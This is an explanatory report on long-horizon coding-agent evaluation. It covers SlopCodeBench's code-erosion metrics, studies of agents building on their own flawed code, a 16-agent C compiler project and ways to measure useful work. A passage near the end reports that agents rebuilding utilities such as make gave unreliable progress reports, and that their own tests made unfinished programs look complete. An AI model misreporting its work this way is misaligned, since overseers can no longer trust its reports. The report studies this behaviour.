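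Day-long tests multiply these costs. EdgeBench needs 402 runs per model for its 134 tasks. If a 12-hour run cost only four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's average run on LHTB 2.0, testing one model would cost about $109,000. The actual cost could be much higher because the conversation grows during a run.

One way to save money is to stop runs that are unlikely to succeed. *EarlyEval* (2026) tries to predict the outcome of a run from its beginning. Two patterns in the LHTB 2.0 records might help with such predictions: runs with more file edits tended to score higher, and runs with long streaks of repeated commands tended to score lower. Setting an earlier cutoff for every run is riskier. Ending every LHTB 2.0 run after two hours would have saved about half the money but missed a fifth of the solutions, including at least half of those found by Hunyuan hy4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

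## Software that one agent keeps extending

Even a test that runs for days usually ends with a single score, and nobody has to change the program afterwards. But most working software keeps getting new features for years. An agent that maintains it has to build on its own earlier decisions, and a bad decision may cause no trouble until a new requirement arrives, so a test of the finished program would miss it.

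Suppose an agent writes a tool that searches code for a pattern, at first only in Python files. It might write one general search function and a small separate part for Python, or it might mix Python's rules into every function. Both versions can pass the same tests. When the owner later asks for JavaScript and C++ too, the first version needs two new parts, while the second needs changes to every function.

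### Thirty-six programs that keep growing

*SlopCodeBench* ("slop" is slang for bulky, low-quality code) includes this search tool as one of its 36 problems (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026). Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. At each checkpoint, the agent gets a new specification and has to extend its earlier program. At later checkpoints, the search tool must match the structure of code as well as its text, correct what it finds, and support Go, Rust and Java. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent chooses the internal design. The agent never sees the tests.

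The agent starts every checkpoint with an empty context. It gets its old files but not its old conversation, so its earlier work can affect its later work only through the files. A long history or a poor compaction summary from an earlier checkpoint therefore cannot cause a decline.

A checkpoint counts as solved if the program passes all the new tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. The best of 15 models, GPT-5.5, solved 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 scored 28.1% without the earlier tests and 66.8% on the core tests alone, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows.

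These are the averages at the first and last checkpoints:

| | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Core tests, pass rate | 64.6% | 35.5% |
| Further tests of functionality, pass rate | 62.7% | 57.7% |
| Error-handling tests, pass rate | 80.1% | 62.2% |
| Functions with high complexity | 3.6 | 23.7 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | 27.5 | 69.0 |

Duplicated code also grew by 96%, and the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. The falling pass rates aren't clear evidence of degradation, because later checkpoints may be harder. Matching the structure of code, for example, is harder than finding a word in a file.

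Newer models have hardly raised the strict score. In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard with 16.3%, having passed three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Agents improved a great deal on other coding tests in the same period, so part of the difficulty may come from the benchmark itself. Agents have to guess edge cases that the specification doesn't mention, and one wrong guess can make them fail every later checkpoint because the old tests carry over.

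### Two measures of quality

Orlanski and colleagues measure quality separately from correctness. Their first measure, structural erosion, starts from cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly the number of branching decisions in a function plus one. A function with complexity C and L lines of code has a "mass" of

C × √L

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its line count. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with a complexity of 2 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 10 each, so erosion is 200/300, or 0.67. If the agent splits the large function into four pieces with a complexity of about 6 each, erosion falls to zero, even if the splits make no sense to a reader.

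The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' attempts at a problem, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had replaced a standard tool for reading command-line options with its own code, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches.

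For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues sampled 13,667 commits (saved sets of changes) from the histories of 473 Python projects written mainly by people:

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per checkpoint | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per checkpoint | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
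| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The levels are easier to compare than the rates because the checkpoints differ. Each agent checkpoint brings a new set of requirements, while each human checkpoint is one of up to 30 commits picked at random from a repository's history, and the next might come a day or a year later. The human projects are also ones that survived long enough to be worth sampling.

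High verbosity doesn't always indicate bad design either. The widely used transformers library scores 0.45, about the same as the agents' code, largely because it keeps a separate file for each family of models and these files repeat code from one another.

### Asking for better code

The standard prompt in these tests asked only for a program that meets the specification. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that made agents plan first and an "anti-slop" prompt that told them to avoid oversized functions and needless checks. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21. Much of the gap between agents and people may therefore come from what the agents were asked to do.

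The prompts mostly improved the code's initial quality and did little to slow its decline. Quality still worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved from start to finish. The two prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average.

Asking an agent to clean up afterwards also has a limited effect. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to improve the same code several times. It reports that most of the improvement came in the first pass, while later passes added code and made its parts more dependent on one another.

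Cleaner code didn't lead to more solved checkpoints. GPT-5.5 solved 9.2% of checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt and 14.8% without it, though a difference of 11 checkpoints could be chance. On the newer leaderboard, Claude Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort and 0.50 at the highest setting, where it cost four times as much and solved slightly fewer checkpoints. Across the whole benchmark, the correlation between erosion and the pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.02. The number of lines was a better predictor, with a correlation of −0.21 with the next checkpoint's pass rate and 0.50 with its cost. These results count against the idea that later work fails because of bad structure.

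### Messy code or inherited bugs

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, directly compared how agents extend their own code and other people's. They used 100 series of three real changes to Python projects. For the second and third changes, the same agent started once from the project developers' code and once from the code it had produced itself, with the same instructions and hidden tests. Ten combinations of model and harness gave 1,996 pairs of runs.

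Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own code. When the program also had to pass all earlier tests, the gap was 14 points. The results depended heavily on whether the agent's code already contained a failure:

| Agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Everything passes, from developers' code | Everything passes, from own code | Gap on the new task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
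| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 points |
| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 points |

Old failures explain nearly all of why agents do worse when they build on their own code. When the old code passed its tests, agents did about as well with their own code as with the developers'. Part of the 21.8-point gap in the first row comes from the scoring, since an agent that doesn't repair an old failure can't pass everything. But agents that inherited failures also did worse on the new task alone. One agent wrote a function that split text into lines and lost the line endings. In its next task, it read that function, reused the same logic and failed again.

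The agents couldn't see the hidden tests, so they often couldn't tell that something was broken. On a real project, agents can usually run the tests for old features, so the harm could be smaller.

The experiment is weaker evidence that structure doesn't matter in the long run. Half of the projects had fewer than 1,750 lines, the developers' typical change was 17 lines, and a mess has little time to build up over two earlier changes. Pan and colleagues also describe a narrow fix that passed its own tests and the next task's, then caused 8 of the third task's 10 tests to fail. The agent had replaced some outdated names only where it needed to, while the developers had redefined them for the whole file. This case is a little unfair to the agent, because the code that broke was written later by the developers and relied on their definitions.

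Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, tested whether code structure alone makes a difference. They made a clean and a messy version of each of six larger projects, keeping the behavior the same, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each of 33 tasks ten times per version. The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. On clean code, it used about 7% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

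The token saving came mainly from tasks that spanned several parts of a program, where the agent used 10.7% fewer input tokens on clean code. The agent used fewer tokens on clean code in only 16 of the 27 tasks designed to show a difference. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code quality, so their finding that quality made no difference to success goes against their employer's commercial interest. Badly structured code might affect a weaker model more. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) reports that medium-sized models broke well-structured code less often than badly structured code when asked to reorganise it, but Claude Code showed no significant difference.

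Messy code seems to make a strong agent slightly slower, while undetected bugs make it fail more often. This is a reason to judge agent-written code not only by how it looks but also by how well later changes go, as *SWE-CI* (2026) does.

### A C compiler in two weeks

Researchers can use much larger programs to study how much useful work agents get done over weeks. The best-known example is a compiler, which turns source code into instructions a computer can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes how 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one for the programming language C in early 2026.

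Each agent worked in a loop. It started each session with an empty context, claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared repository, did the work, merged it with the other agents' changes and removed the file. No agent was in charge. The finished compiler could build the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) for three kinds of processor, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

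| | Total | Per session | Per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | nearly 2,000 | | 0.1 |
| Cost | just under $20,000 | $10 | |
| Input tokens | 2 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Output tokens | 140 million | 70,000 | 7,000 |
| Lines in the finished compiler | 100,000 | 50 | 5 |

The model wrote 1,400 tokens for every line in the finished compiler. A line of code takes perhaps 10 to 15 tokens, so about 99% of the model's output must have been something else, such as reasoning, commands and code it later replaced.

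Progress slowed at least twice in ways the averages don't show. At first, agents could each pick a different failing test. When they moved on to the Linux kernel, all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in that selection, and each agent could look for a different bug.

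Near the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic tests that stopped agents from submitting such changes, but still couldn't fix several of the compiler's limitations. The agents never got it to generate small enough code for the 16-bit mode in which some processors start up. That code was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux allows 32, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. The programs it produces also run less efficiently than GCC's with all optimisations switched off.

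Carlini concludes that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability, but the 100,000 lines of existing code might be the obstacle instead. An evaluator could ask new agents to write the 16-bit generator for a small, clean compiler. If they succeeded there but kept failing in the large one, the codebase would be the more likely cause.

### Lines, commits and useful work

Five lines per dollar is a poor measure of what the money bought. Carlini noticed that agents often rewrote functions that already existed, and gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. If that agent removes 400 lines in a session, its output is −400 lines, even though the compiler is better. Another agent might get the kernel to start by changing one line.

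Counting commits has the same problem. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues, based on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, that autonomous agents raised the number of commits by 180% but the number of releases by only 30%. Each release therefore took about twice as many commits as before.

Some of the extra code tests and checks the rest. *Model-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes a 20-week project in which six to eight agents made about 200 commits a day. Quality fell as the system grew, which led to more tests and automatic checks. This supporting code grew from 850 lines to about 3,000 for every 1,000 lines of the product itself. It may have been worth adding, but a count of all lines would include it as if it were new features.

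Passing tests is a better measure when someone other than the agent wrote the tests. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), agents rebuilt standard utilities such as make, which manages how other programs are built. Their progress reports were often unreliable, and their own tests could make an unfinished program look complete. Using the new make to build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software was a much stronger check. Tests can also miss inefficient code. For a small indexing program called ptx, the agents chose a method whose running time grows with the square of the input's length, so ten times as much text takes about a hundred times as long.

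Carlini's agents had unusually good tests and could compare their work against GCC. Few projects already have a finished, correct version of the program being built. Carlini also spent most of his effort on the tests and tools around the agents, and the $20,000 doesn't include that work.

A very high rate of commits can depend on tolerating errors. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had hundreds of agents spend a week building a web browser. The agents made 10 million tool calls in total and up to 1,000 commits an hour. When Cursor required every commit to be free of errors, one small mistake could hold up the whole system, so Cursor accepted a small, steady error rate instead.

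In an early version, 20 agents got only as much done as one to three would have, because they spent most of their time waiting for access to a shared file. In a later run, agents split the browser from one large program into many independent parts, which cut the time they spent waiting for it to compile and raised throughput several times over. The bad structure had made later work much slower because of compile time, not because the agents had difficulty understanding the code.

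### Turning a showcase into a measurement

Both companies sell the agents they describe and have little reason to publish a project that failed. Lin does report several failed designs, and Carlini gave the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real program. This comparison between models is useful, but it doesn't show what a second team of Opus 4.6 agents would have achieved, or whether one agent with the same budget would have done as well.

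*TheBotCompany* (2026) provides a fuller record of its agents' work. They completed 164 milestones in 616 work cycles and 142 hours, or about 3.8 cycles per milestone. The paper also reports how often cycles failed, how long recovery took and how often a checking agent rejected the work. Because milestones can differ greatly in size, agents could complete them at a steady rate even if the amount of work they did per cycle changed.

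Outsiders could recover part of the record for the compiler now, because its code and history are public. They could run the same test suites on versions from a hundred points in the two weeks. The small files that agents used to claim tasks should also show roughly when each task began and ended. Sessions that produced nothing may have left no trace, so a full account would need Anthropic's logs, with the time, tokens, cost and outcome of every session and a note of each change Carlini made to the tests.

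With those logs, an evaluator could count the tests that each session fixed and subtract the ones it broke. A $10 session that fixes 12 tests and breaks 9 has a net gain of 3, which works out to $3.33 per test, compared with 83 cents if only the fixes are counted. The net gain per dollar would probably fall during the build anyway, as the easy tests ran out.

The evaluator could avoid that problem by repeating a task of fixed difficulty. After every 200 sessions, they could copy the repository and ask ten new agents to make the same small change, such as adding a particular warning message. At $10 per attempt, all ten rounds would cost $1,000, or 5% of the original budget. If the change took more tokens or broke more tests each time, the growing codebase would be the cause. The evaluator could then repeat the last round on a tidied copy of the compiler to measure how much of the trouble came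 from its structure rather than its size.
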